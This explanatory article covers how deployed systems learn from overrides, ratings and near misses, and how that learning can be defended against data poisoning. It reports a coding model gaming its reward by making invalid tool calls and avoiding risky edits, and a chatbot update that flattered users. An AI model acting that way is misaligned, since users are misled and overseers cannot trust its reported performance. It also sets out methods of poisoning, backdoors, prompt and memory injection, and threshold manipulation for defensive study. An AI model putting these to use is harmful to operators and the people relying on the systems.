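# Learning from overrides and corrections in deployed AI systems, and protecting that learning from false signals

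## Background: how evidence from use changes a deployed system

Many organisations keep adjusting an AI system after deploying it, using evidence such as alerts that staff dismissed, answers that users rated or rewrote, and failures that somebody caught in time. This evidence is plentiful and comes from real cases, which test data only imitate. But anyone who can produce it can also fake it in large quantities, so that the system learns the wrong lesson. Preventing this while still learning from use is partly a machine-learning problem and partly a security problem.

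### A dismissed alert

In card fraud detection, for example, a model scores each payment for fraud risk. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes how retail banks then apply business and fraud rules to the score and alert the customer if the payment meets the rules' conditions. If the customer does not respond, or the payment does not qualify for automatic handling, the alert goes to a specialist. Suppose a specialist opens an alert on a 900-euro payment to a furniture shop, finds that the customer has just moved house, and clicks "not fraud". The payment goes through, and the click gives it a label, a known answer that a model can learn from.

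*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes how one industrial system used such verdicts. The system raised 100 alerts a day, a limit based on cost and how the work was organised. The investigators' verdicts trained a "feedback classifier", a model that learned from recently alerted payments. The final score combined this model with a second, "delayed" classifier, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set the feedback classifier's share. In a system of this kind, next week's furniture purchase may score slightly lower as a result of the verdict and no longer be among the 100 alerts. The effect of a single verdict is small, but many similar verdicts can change the scores considerably.

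The resulting record is skewed even when everyone is honest. Nobody investigates payments that raised no alert, and banks drop some alerts or leave them in a backlog because specialists run out of time. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that automatic blocking leaves more gaps, because a blocked order never leads to the later escalation that would have settled whether it was fraud.

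### The signals

The dismissed alert is an override, a person's decision to set aside or reverse what the system decided or proposed. A correction is a signal that specifies the right output, as when a translator rewrites a machine's sentence. Overriding a yes-or-no decision also corrects it, because reversing "fraud" leaves only "not fraud". With free text, a person can override the output without correcting it. For example, a user who deletes a chatbot's draft doesn't show what a good draft would contain.

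A near miss is an event in which the system erred or almost erred but no harm followed. For example, the fraud model approves a large transfer to a swindler, but a branch clerk stops it because the customer's behavior seems odd. The model raised no alert that anyone could dismiss, so the event may go unrecorded unless the clerk writes it down.

Ratings are explicit judgements of quality. ChatGPT collects them through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI uses them to help teach its models how to behave, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An implicit reaction is behaviour from which the operator infers a judgement the user never stated. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, tracks whether code written by its model Composer stays in the user's project and whether the user follows up with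 a complaint. These reactions need interpretation, since code may stay because it is good or because nobody looked at it again. All five kinds are operational signals once someone has recorded them while the system is in use.

### What a signal can change

The simplest thing to change is the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. Suppose a bank alerts on every payment that scores above 0.80. If analysts keep dismissing the alerts between 0.80 and 0.85, the bank can raise the threshold to 0.85. This reduces false positives (harmless cases that the system treats as harmful), but a fraud that scores 0.82 becomes a false negative (a harmful case that the system lets through). As long as the model stays the same, moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, covers methods that readjust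 thresholds from user feedback and describes them as especially useful in work that doesn't need an instant reaction, such as fraud review.

A signal can also change the model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to the answers in a set of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller or newer set, here the labelled alerts. A common form of fine-tuning for language models is preference tuning, which makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. A model can do well on its training examples by learning patterns that don't hold in other cases, so developers test each new version on a held-out set of cases that are never used in training.

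Other systems leave the weights unchanged and consult a store of examples or notes. *PersonaAgent* (2026) describes a transaction scorer that keeps its detector frozen and adjusts the scores using a memory of profiles that can be refreshed. Its evaluation sorts the changed alerts into four groups: anomalies the old system missed and the new one catches, false alerts withdrawn, false alerts introduced, and correct detections lost. The same groups work equally well for evaluating a new threshold or new weights. One update can produce all four kinds of change, so a drop in the number of alerts does not by itself mean that the system has improved. For example, an update could reduce the number of alerts by withdrawing a hundred false ones while also missing three large frauds that the old system caught.

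### The loop

After an analyst clicks, someone has to record the signal, screen it, use it to update the system, test the new version, release it and monitor what happens next. The process is a feedback loop, because the new version determines which alerts the analysts see and therefore influences the signals they give next.

Cursor can run the cycle in about five hours. In each cycle, its software collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer and converts these interactions into rewards, numbers that represent how good an output was. A training run then adjusts the weights, and the company deploys the new version if it does well on test suites that check for regressions. Jackson and colleagues report that in comparison tests on Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These are the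 company's own figures, and it gives no error margins.

Their account also includes two failures. At first the team discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

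*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys published work on the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Analysts on these teams confirm false positives every day, and their verdicts could be used to adjust suppression rules and detector thresholds, but the survey finds that published work has only partly developed a way to do this. It still lacks a formal, auditable interface for making such changes without creating blind spots that attackers control. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections* that, for the most capable models, a rapid stream of small updates can also introduce new risks if developers do not assess each one before release.

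### Data poisoning and signal injection

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from in order to change the model's behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006 and classifies attacks by the attacker's goal.

General degradation, or availability poisoning, makes a model worse overall until people can no longer use it. In an early demonstration, researchers fed a spam filter junk mail padded with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block honest messages. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for a few chosen cases or one chosen group. A fraud ring would normally prefer this, since it gains little from a fraud model that fails everywhere, and the bank would soon notice the failures. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a hidden trigger. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images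 and changed their labels. The classifier then gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. Ordinary performance measures usually reveal general degradation, according to NIST, whereas targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against.

Signal injection is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker deliberately produces false operational signals. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A travel-booking agent learns from ratings which flight providers its users like. A botnet gives five stars whenever the agent picks one expensive scam provider and one star whenever it picks a legitimate one, until the agent prefers the scam provider. The attacker needs access only to the rating button, not to the training code or the weights.

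Some attackers don't need to dismiss alerts themselves. NIST describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but someone else labels them. A fraud ring could make a run of harmless purchases that resemble its planned thefts, and honest analysts would then dismiss the resulting alerts. Who can carry out such attacks, and how well past attempts have worked, are empirical questions.

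Feedback loops also go wrong without an attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so every one of those ratings could have been sincere. Honest error of this kind differs from signal injection in intent, which a single record does not show.

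Drift is a change in the cases themselves. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) explains that the rule a fraud model learned from its training data stops fitting new payments, and that operators mostly find out when errors rise. Some drift is natural, such as a change in shopping habits, and some comes from fraudsters who change their methods to evade the current model. These fraudsters aren't trying to influence how the next version is trained, but retraining a model to keep up with drift can give other attackers a chance to do so. Operators of industrial plants, for example, retrain their attack detectors on operating data because sensor readings drift. NIST cites work in which an attacker imitates corrupted sensors during this retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack.

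In prompt injection, text from a user, a web page or a tool enters a language model's prompt and overrides the developer's instructions. This is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. On its own, the attack affects a single run and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It becomes poisoning if a later update trains the model on the output. It can also outlast the run if the system writes the result into its notes. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker plants a false medical record in an agent's long-term memory, and the record distorts the dosage recommended to a clinician in a later session.

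### Why organisations update anyway

A system that doesn't learn from its errors repeats them. The furniture buyer gets the same alert next month, and the swindler whom the clerk stopped tries another branch. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) measured what human feedback adds by comparing several algorithms with and without human annotations on two fraud datasets. The annotations raised recall, the share of frauds caught, by an average of 6.81% in one dataset and 4.31% in the other. Propagating that feedback through the data added another 2 to 3%.

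In *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the most general argument for updating deployed systems. They object to what they call train-then-fix, in which developers train a system, freeze it and retrain it only when its performance falls below an acceptable level. Their premise is that most deployed systems face a world too complex to represent fully or to master in any finite period of training, so no achievable version will be the best one for every future situation. If a reward signal is still available after release, a condition they call measurable deployment, a system that stops learning misses possible improvements.

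The world also keeps changing after a system is frozen. Behdin and colleagues trace this to four sources. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when recommendations change people's tastes. Outside conditions shift with the seasons or as hardware wears out. Operators revise their goals, and situations arise that are unlike anything in training.

The paper's evidence is encouraging but thin. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and is updated every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's ride-matching system, which began learning from live outcomes in 2021, brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year. Both results come from the companies, and as the paper presents them, neither separates the benefit of constant updating from that of a better training method.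 A small simulation tests constant updating more directly. A controller had to raise a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, and one that never stopped learning outperformed frozen copies taken every 30,000 steps. Without the rust, the frozen copies eventually did just as well.

One objection to letting a deployed system update itself is that periodic retraining already adapts it. The paper largely accepts this, but objects that people decide when to retrain, when the system could decide for itself. Another objection is that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively before release. The paper replies that a fixed system degrades too, and recommends continuous validation with a fallback version available. Lyft alternated between policies in live operation before its global rollout. This reply is weaker when someone attacks the system, because a fixed model gets worse only as fast as the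 world around it changes, while an updating model is exposed to whoever supplies its signals.

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to deployments where the signal "exists and can be trusted". They say a failing sensor could poison learning, yet they count click-through and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, even though outsiders can manufacture clicks. They give operators a good reason to use a trustworthy signal but don't explain how to establish that a signal is trustworthy. That depends first on what the operators recorded about it.

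## Recording overrides and near misses so that they can serve as evidence

When a doctor dismisses a drug alert, the log records that the prescription went ahead, but not whether the alert was wrong. The system or the doctor may have made a mistake. The doctor may also have known something the system did not, such as that the patient stopped taking the other drug last week, or may have been busy and dismissed the alert without reading it. Training the model to treat every override as a false alarm helps if the alert was wrong, but if the doctor was wrong, it teaches the model to suppress alerts that patients need. If the patient's medication list was out of date, someone should correct the list and leave the model alone. A dismissal made in haste provides no evidence about whether the alert was right.

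Much of the evidence on how often these things happen comes from hospitals, which have logged overrides of drug alerts for more than twenty years. Researchers have checked samples of these overrides against patients' charts. Most of the alerts come from fixed rules rather than trained models, but a click on "override" is equally hard to interpret in both cases.

### Overridden drug alerts

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examines 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, although the hospitals had already tuned the alert rules to reduce false alarms. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. A panel of physicians and pharmacists checked these 496 overrides against clinical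 evidence and drug-safety references and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Because the sample covers only the heaviest overriders, the 68.2% doesn't describe prescribers in general.

If the hospitals had used all 496 overrides as "false alarm" labels, nearly a third of the labels would have taught the system to ignore a real danger. Many of the appropriate overrides weren't responses to false alarms either. Prescribers had to choose a reason, and the two they chose most often were "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%) and "will adjust dose as recommended" (16.9%). Prescribers who gave either reason were accepting the warning. A doctor who keeps the drug and orders a blood test has overridden a correct alert and used it well, so the alert and the response have to be judged separately.

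Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied 382 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts were of 20 kinds of medication alert that doctors there often overrode. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records to judge whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor responded appropriately. They judged only 7.3% of the alerts relevant, but 92.4% of the responses appropriate. In 340 cases a doctor rightly overrode an irrelevant alert, and in 15 a doctor wrongly overrode a relevant one. Treating an override as a sign of a false alarm would have been correct about 96% of the time in this sample, compared with at most 68% in the Harvard sample.

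The Seoul log was nevertheless a poor guide to which alerts mattered. Of the alerts it listed as overridden, 7% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those it listed as heeded. One reason is that many doctors dropped an order after an alert and then entered the same prescription again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, and their totals imply that at least 155 of the 182 "heeded" alerts were really overrides. An expert's judgment is better evidence than a click, but it can also be wrong, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the kappa scale, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.47 on the alerts and only 0.28 on the responses.

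Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found very wide ranges.

| Alert about | Share that prescribers overrode | Share of overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
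| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

These ranges are too wide for any hospital to take its rate of appropriate overrides from another hospital's study. Reviewers in these studies mostly agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, but each team had settled its criteria beforehand. High agreement shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lax. Only five of the 23 studies tracked patient outcomes. All five found more drug-related harm after inappropriate overrides, which is some reassurance that the reviewers' judgments reflected real risk to patients.

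The zero in the table comes from *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care units where prescribers could give "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for an override. Two reviewers examined 93 such overrides. They agreed with the prescriber in 40 of 48 allergy cases and 21 of 30 dose cases, but in none of the 15 drug-interaction cases. Their criteria for interactions were strict, since they judged an override inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Even so, the value of this reason as evidence that an alert was wrong ranged from high for allergy alerts to none for interaction alerts.

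The allergy cases also show that the fault can lie in the data behind an alert. In 30 of the 40 appropriate overrides, the patient had already tolerated the drug. Five others came from bad ingredient matches, such as an allergy entry for heparin that also listed the saline it came in. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the others could set off the same alerts again. Raising a threshold would hide these alerts without correcting the data that caused them.

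When people override nearly every alert, their overrides no longer distinguish good alerts from bad ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless override reason, such as the default.

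The team therefore used the record of drugs that patients had received, which didn't depend on the click. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely. They concede that habitual overriding could also explain the pattern, and an administration record doesn't prove that the patient had no reaction.

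Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Other alerts reach someone who can't act yet. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic caused nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent one reminded staff to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The alert was correct that the medicines were unverified, but physicians triggered it when they opened the form before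 the pharmacist had finished with it.

### Cases that nobody reviewed

People can override only what the system shows them, so a missed fraud leaves no override. If the system learns only from dismissed alerts, every signal it gets is a reason to alert less. When a bank raises its alert threshold in response, analysts no longer see the payments just below the new threshold and can't discover that some of them were thefts.

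Many flagged cases go unreviewed as well. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Fuse*, report from experience that a ten-person security team can process about 300 of the thousands of alerts it receives each day. The log should record the rest as "not reviewed". If the software stores them as confirmed because nobody dismissed them, the model will learn from them as if someone had reviewed and confirmed them.

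Near misses can supply the missing signals, since many of them are errors that the system let through. But the number recorded depends on how readily people report them. A rise from twenty reports last month to forty this month could mean that errors doubled or that the reporting form got shorter. The count is more useful when people catch the errors at a fixed step that every case passes through. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes such a step in a hospital pharmacy. Software checks each order first, and a pharmacist then separates the true alerts from the false ones. Before the drugs leave the pharmacy, a dispensing pharmacist reviews all the orders, including those that the software wrongly passed. Pharmacists who find a gap in the rules can apply to have them changed.

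Most organisations can't check every case twice, but they can check a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose a bank scores 100,000 payments, investigates 100 alerts and confirms 40 frauds. It has found 60 false positives but doesn't know how many frauds are among the other 99,900 payments. Its analysts then investigate 1,000 of those, drawn at random, and find two frauds. At that rate, the system missed about 200 frauds in total, so it caught roughly 40 out of 240, or 17%.

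The estimate is rough. Finding two frauds in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.024% to 0.72%, or 24 to 720 missed frauds. Even if the analysts had found none, they could have ruled out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, so up to about 300 frauds could still have been missed.

A thousand extra investigations is a lot for a team that manages 100 a day. The bank could spread them out, reviewing ten sampled payments a day for 100 days. It could also sample more heavily where errors are more likely, for instance one in ten of the payments that score between 0.70 and 0.80 and one in 10,000 of those that score lower. Each fraud found is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so it counts as 10 frauds in the upper band and 10,000 in the lower. This weighting works only if the bank records how each case was chosen for review and its chance of selection. Mixing sampled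 cases with ordinary alerts and hiding the scores also helps, because an analyst who knows that the model did not flag a payment may review it less carefully.

### What a takeover means to a robot

Researchers who train robots face the same problem of interpretation, but in an easier setting. A person watches the robot work and takes the controls when something goes wrong. The takeover is an override, and the movements that follow are a correction. The person also watches when the robot does well, so researchers learn something even when the person doesn't intervene, whereas a bank learns nothing when no analyst looks at a payment.

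The usual method, imitation learning, trains the robot's policy (the model that chooses its actions) to copy the human's movements, so it needs a skilled human. *RLIF* (2023), by Luo, Dong and colleagues, instead takes its reward from the decision to intervene. The robot learns to avoid situations in which people take over, so the person must recognise trouble but need not be an expert at fixing it. The method also needs no separate measure of success. However, it depends on people taking over at the right time. A nervous supervisor who takes over too early penalises good behaviour, and if the method were applied to an alert system whose staff override 98.9% of alerts, it would penalise nearly every alert.

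*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other methods that put more effort into interpreting the human. MILE, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models how people decide to intervene, and learns from the moments when they hold back as well as from the takeovers. Sirius estimates how far the human trusted each part of the robot's behaviour and gives the trusted parts more weight when the policy learns to copy them. Both can learn more from periods without intervention than is possible with a simple log, but they depend on a good model of the person, and a model fitted to an attentive supervisor would be wrong about a distracted one.

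Gu and colleagues avoid most of this interpretation in their system, TIDE. It marks every action as coming from the human or the policy, and they specify that the mark is not a reward, a correctness label or a quality score. The system cuts the recording into stretches of 50 actions and discards any stretch that mixes the two sources. During training, the policy learns which actions go with which mark. When the robot later works alone, the mark is set to "human", which steers the policy towards the behaviour it learned to associate with people.

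When the task was to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder, people controlled only 3.69% of the recorded time steps, so keeping only those steps would have discarded nearly all the data. The team compared three versions over 20 unassisted attempts each, counting two milestones per attempt. TIDE reached 80.0% of the milestones, compared with 65.0% without the marks and 67.5% with human actions alone. These gaps are five or six milestones out of 40 on a single task, and the team did not measure how much results vary between training sessions.

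TIDE records who acted separately from any judgement of how well they acted, and other systems could do the same with little effort. However, TIDE stores only episodes that the operator has confirmed as successful and discards the failures, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge may introduce selection bias. Cursor's team had a similar problem when it discarded invalid tool calls and its model learned to make more of them.

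### A record that others can check later

A useful record describes what happened and has space to add a judgment about it. Six fields cover most of the information that the studies above had to reconstruct from charts.

**Sender and authority.** A few people can produce a large share of the signals. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts about kidney function and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. If the log omits the sender, the habits of those 40 people look like the opinion of the whole staff. Override rates can also vary by role. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Emergency staff overrode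 it 3 times out of 75, and rheumatologists 64 times out of 112. The rheumatologists may know these drugs better or may be more used to prescribing them, but no one can investigate this unless the record includes the role. Authority means what the sender was entitled to decide. For example, a bank customer can confirm a purchase on their own account but can't declare a shop honest.

Each record should include the **model version**, with the threshold and any rules in force, because a complaint about one version may no longer apply to the next. This information also helps engineers later trace which signals shaped which version.

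The **full context** of a case is a copy of what the system received, what it produced and what the person saw, along with how the case came up for review. A copy is necessary because charts and account histories change. For example, reviewers could not use a log of clicks to find the fault in one Mayo alert about suicide risk, which fired on diagnoses such as depression in a patient's long-term problem list even when the patient had been admitted for something else.

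The stated reason for an override is a claim that someone can check. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers had monitored the patient in only 43 of the 121 appropriate overrides where they had promised to. In another 80 cases, prescribers chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them. A good list of reasons has no default option and has separate options for "the alert is wrong", "the alert is right and I will manage the risk", "not now" and "not my patient".

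Recording the time of each override can help explain a change in how often people override an alert. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the alert and no change to it, but because the overrides were dated, Al Wahsh and colleagues could connect the rise to the end of universal masking at the clinic around that time. Times recorded to the second also show whether anyone could have read the alert before dismissing it.

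The **later outcome** should come from a source the sender doesn't control, such as a laboratory, a chargeback or a reviewer who wasn't involved. It needs its own date and a waiting period that suits the case. Slight and colleagues allowed three days for the test that goes with the drug methotrexate and twelve weeks for a muscle-enzyme test. The outcome is "pending" until the period ends and becomes "unknown" if nothing has arrived by then.

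An invented case shows how the fields work together. A hospital uses a model to score new prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions. A physician orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect the antibiotic can strengthen.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender and authority | Physician 2231, signed in with a hospital card, entitled to prescribe for this patient |
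| Model version | Interaction model 4.2, threshold 0.80 |
| Full context | Score 0.91; both drugs and doses; current medication list; latest clotting test; alert text; case flagged by the model |
| Stated reason | "Will monitor as recommended" |
| Time | Alert on 3 March at 10:42:05, override at 10:42:09 |
| Later outcome | Pending; clotting test due by 24 March |

On 3 March the hospital knows only that the physician overrode the alert after four seconds. A system that learned from the click alone would record the alert as a false alarm and score the next such prescription lower. On 8 March the laboratory reports that the patient's blood is clotting too slowly, and a pharmacist reduces the warfarin. The hospital adds both facts as new entries without changing the original ones. The alert was right and the physician's response was acceptable, so the case enters the training data as a correct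 alert.

If no test result has arrived by 24 March, the promised monitoring did not happen, and the case instead stays out of training until an expert has reviewed it. A normal result would not make the alert false, because the alert warned of a risk, and a patient can face a real risk without coming to harm. If the patient had stopped taking warfarin in February, the hospital should correct the medication list and not change the alert threshold.

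The same format can also record a near miss. Suppose the model had scored the prescription at 0.40 and raised no alert, but the dispensing pharmacist had stopped the prescription. The pharmacist is the sender, the stated reason is "interaction not flagged", and the context field includes the fact that the case came from a check that covers every order. Unlike the physician's override, this record is a reason to alert more often.

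## Turning signals into threshold changes and model updates

A bank with a month of well-recorded overrides can use them to move the threshold, retrain the model, or edit a store of examples that the system consults. The threshold is the best place to start because it is a single number, and simple algebra gives the exact effect of false signals on it.

### A threshold that follows the override share

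Suppose a bank accepts that 20% of its alerts will be false alarms. A much lower share would suggest that the threshold is so high that the bank misses frauds, while a higher share wastes the analysts' time. Let α = 0.20 be this target, and let η be a small number that sets the step size. After each reviewed alert, the threshold rises by η(1−α) if the analyst overrode the alert and falls by ηα if the analyst confirmed it.

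The bank's figures here are invented for illustration. With η = 0.001, an override raises the threshold by 0.0008 and a confirmation lowers it by 0.0002, so one override cancels four confirmations. If analysts override 30 of 100 alerts, the threshold rises by 0.024 and falls by 0.014, which takes it from 0.80 to 0.81. If they override 20 of 100, the two movements cancel. The threshold therefore settles where the override share equals α, provided that a higher threshold leaves a smaller share of false alarms.

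The rule adapts quantile tracking, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) use in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* to adjust the width of a forecast's range. Their threshold rises when the true value is outside the range and drops when it is inside. They prove that the share of misses approaches α for any data, as long as the scores are bounded. They also warn that large steps make the ranges volatile, while very small steps may not keep up with rapid change.

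After T reviewed alerts, the threshold has moved by ηT times the difference between the recorded override share and α. If it has moved by only 0.05 after 10,000 alerts, the recorded share must have been within half a percentage point of 20%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the original guarantee holds for any sequence of data, which would include data an adversary chose. But the guarantee assumes truthful error reports. When someone falsifies the reports, the rule still brings the recorded share to 20%, so a dashboard tracking this share would look normal throughout an attack.

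### False overrides and false confirmations

Suppose that an attacker gets correct alerts overridden, for example through accomplices who assure the bank that a suspicious payment was their own. Let q be the share of reviewed alerts that are falsely overridden, and let h be the override share among all the others, where the verdicts are honest. The recorded override share is then q + (1−q)h. The threshold settles when this equals α, which gives

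h = (α − q) / (1 − q).

With α = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the honest override share settles at 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%. To reach that lower share the threshold must rise, and the bank misses more frauds. One set of daily figures that fits the formula is:

| Per day | No attack | Attack, after the threshold settles |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed alerts | 100 | 80 |
| Frauds that analysts confirm | 80 | 64 |
| False alarms that analysts override | 20 | 12 |
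| False overrides | 0 | 4 |
| Recorded override share | 20% | 20% |
| Honest override share | 20% | 15.8% |

Four false overrides a day cause the bank to miss 16 frauds a day that it would otherwise have confirmed, in addition to the four that the attacker hid directly. The analysts also see fewer false alarms, so they may think the system has improved.

The formula has no solution once q exceeds 0.20, because h can't be negative. Even if the analysts honestly confirm all the remaining alerts, the false overrides alone keep the recorded share above the target, and the threshold keeps rising. With q = 0.25 and η = 0.001, the threshold rises by at least 0.00005 per reviewed alert on average. It would go from 0.80 to 1.00, the top of the scale, within about 4,000 alerts, or 40 days at 100 alerts a day.

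All this assumes that the attacker's cases continue to be reviewed. If those cases score 0.82 and the threshold passes 0.82, they stop raising alerts, q falls to zero and honest verdicts bring the threshold back down. The attacker therefore needs cases that score above the rising threshold. An attacker who can produce them benefits from the rise, because honest alerts become rarer. Four false overrides a day make up 3.8% of the reviews when there are 100 honest alerts, but 5% when there are 76. Harmless purchases that imitate fraud have the same effect on the threshold, even though analysts are right to override those alerts.

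An attacker can also push the other way by getting false alarms confirmed as fraud. The recorded override share is then (1−q)h, and the threshold settles where

h = α / (1 − q).

With q = 0.05, the honest override share settles at 21.1%. The lower threshold catches more frauds but raises more false alarms, which could help an attacker who wants to exhaust the analysts or block a competitor's customers. The threshold falls without limit only if q exceeds 0.80, compared with 0.20 for false overrides, because each confirmation moves it only a quarter as far as an override does. The attack also weakens as the threshold falls, because honest alerts increase and a fixed number of false confirmations becomes a smaller share.

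Careless reviewers can do similar damage without an attacker. If analysts click the wrong button 5% of the time at random, the honest share settles at (0.20 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or 16.7%. Their mistakes don't cancel out because most alerts are correct, which gives analysts more chances to override wrongly than to confirm wrongly. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies the general case for the original forecasting rule. Its bound on the resulting error includes one term for the imbalance between the two kinds of false report and another for the drift that wrong steps cause in the threshold.

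Developers can correct for random mistakes in feedback. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, tested the rule on image classification, where the threshold decides how many candidate labels the system lists for each picture. They aimed for lists that contained the right label 90% of the time, and replaced 15% of the feedback labels with random ones. The lists missed that target by 8.4 percentage points and averaged 171 labels. Correcting for the known noise rate reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average list to 13 labels. But the correction assumes that errors are spread evenly over all labels at a known rate, whereas an attacker chooses which cases to falsify and doesn't disclose how many.

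### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The simple rule controls the share of false alarms among the alerts, but not how many real cases the system misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents a method that limits the misses directly. In one example, a model that diagnoses brain scans may receive scans of a disease that was not in its training data. Each scan gets a score for how familiar it looks. Scans at or below the threshold go to an expert, and the model diagnoses the rest alone. The dangerous error is for the model to diagnose an unfamiliar scan alone. The researchers call this a false positive, but it corresponds to a missed fraud, which the bank would call a false negative.

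The system starts by sending every case to the experts, and it records the scores of the cases they identify as unfamiliar. For any possible threshold, the share of these cases scoring above it estimates the error rate. Once the threshold starts to come down, cases above it would no longer reach the experts, so the system also sends the experts a random fraction p of those cases. Each unfamiliar case found this way counts 1/p times, or five times in the experiments, where p was 0.2. The system then adds a margin for sampling error and chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the limit, such as 5%.

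The margin shrinks as the list grows. It is valid for all thresholds and all times simultaneously, so the system can update after every case without weakening the guarantee. With high probability, the true error rate never exceeds the limit after an initial number of cases. In the experiments, the team used a smaller margin tuned by simulation, because the theoretical one can be too pessimistic in practice. The error rate stayed at or below 5% as long as the data didn't change. Fixed thresholds on the same image benchmark can let through 60% to 96% of unfamiliar cases.

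The guarantee takes time to become useful. In simulations, experts had to review about 1,770 cases before the model could handle any alone when 20% of cases were unfamiliar, and about 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include roughly 350 unfamiliar cases. If a bank had no earlier frauds to start from and 240 of every 100,000 payments were fraudulent, it would need nearly 150,000 reviews to find that many frauds, or about four years at 100 reviews a day.

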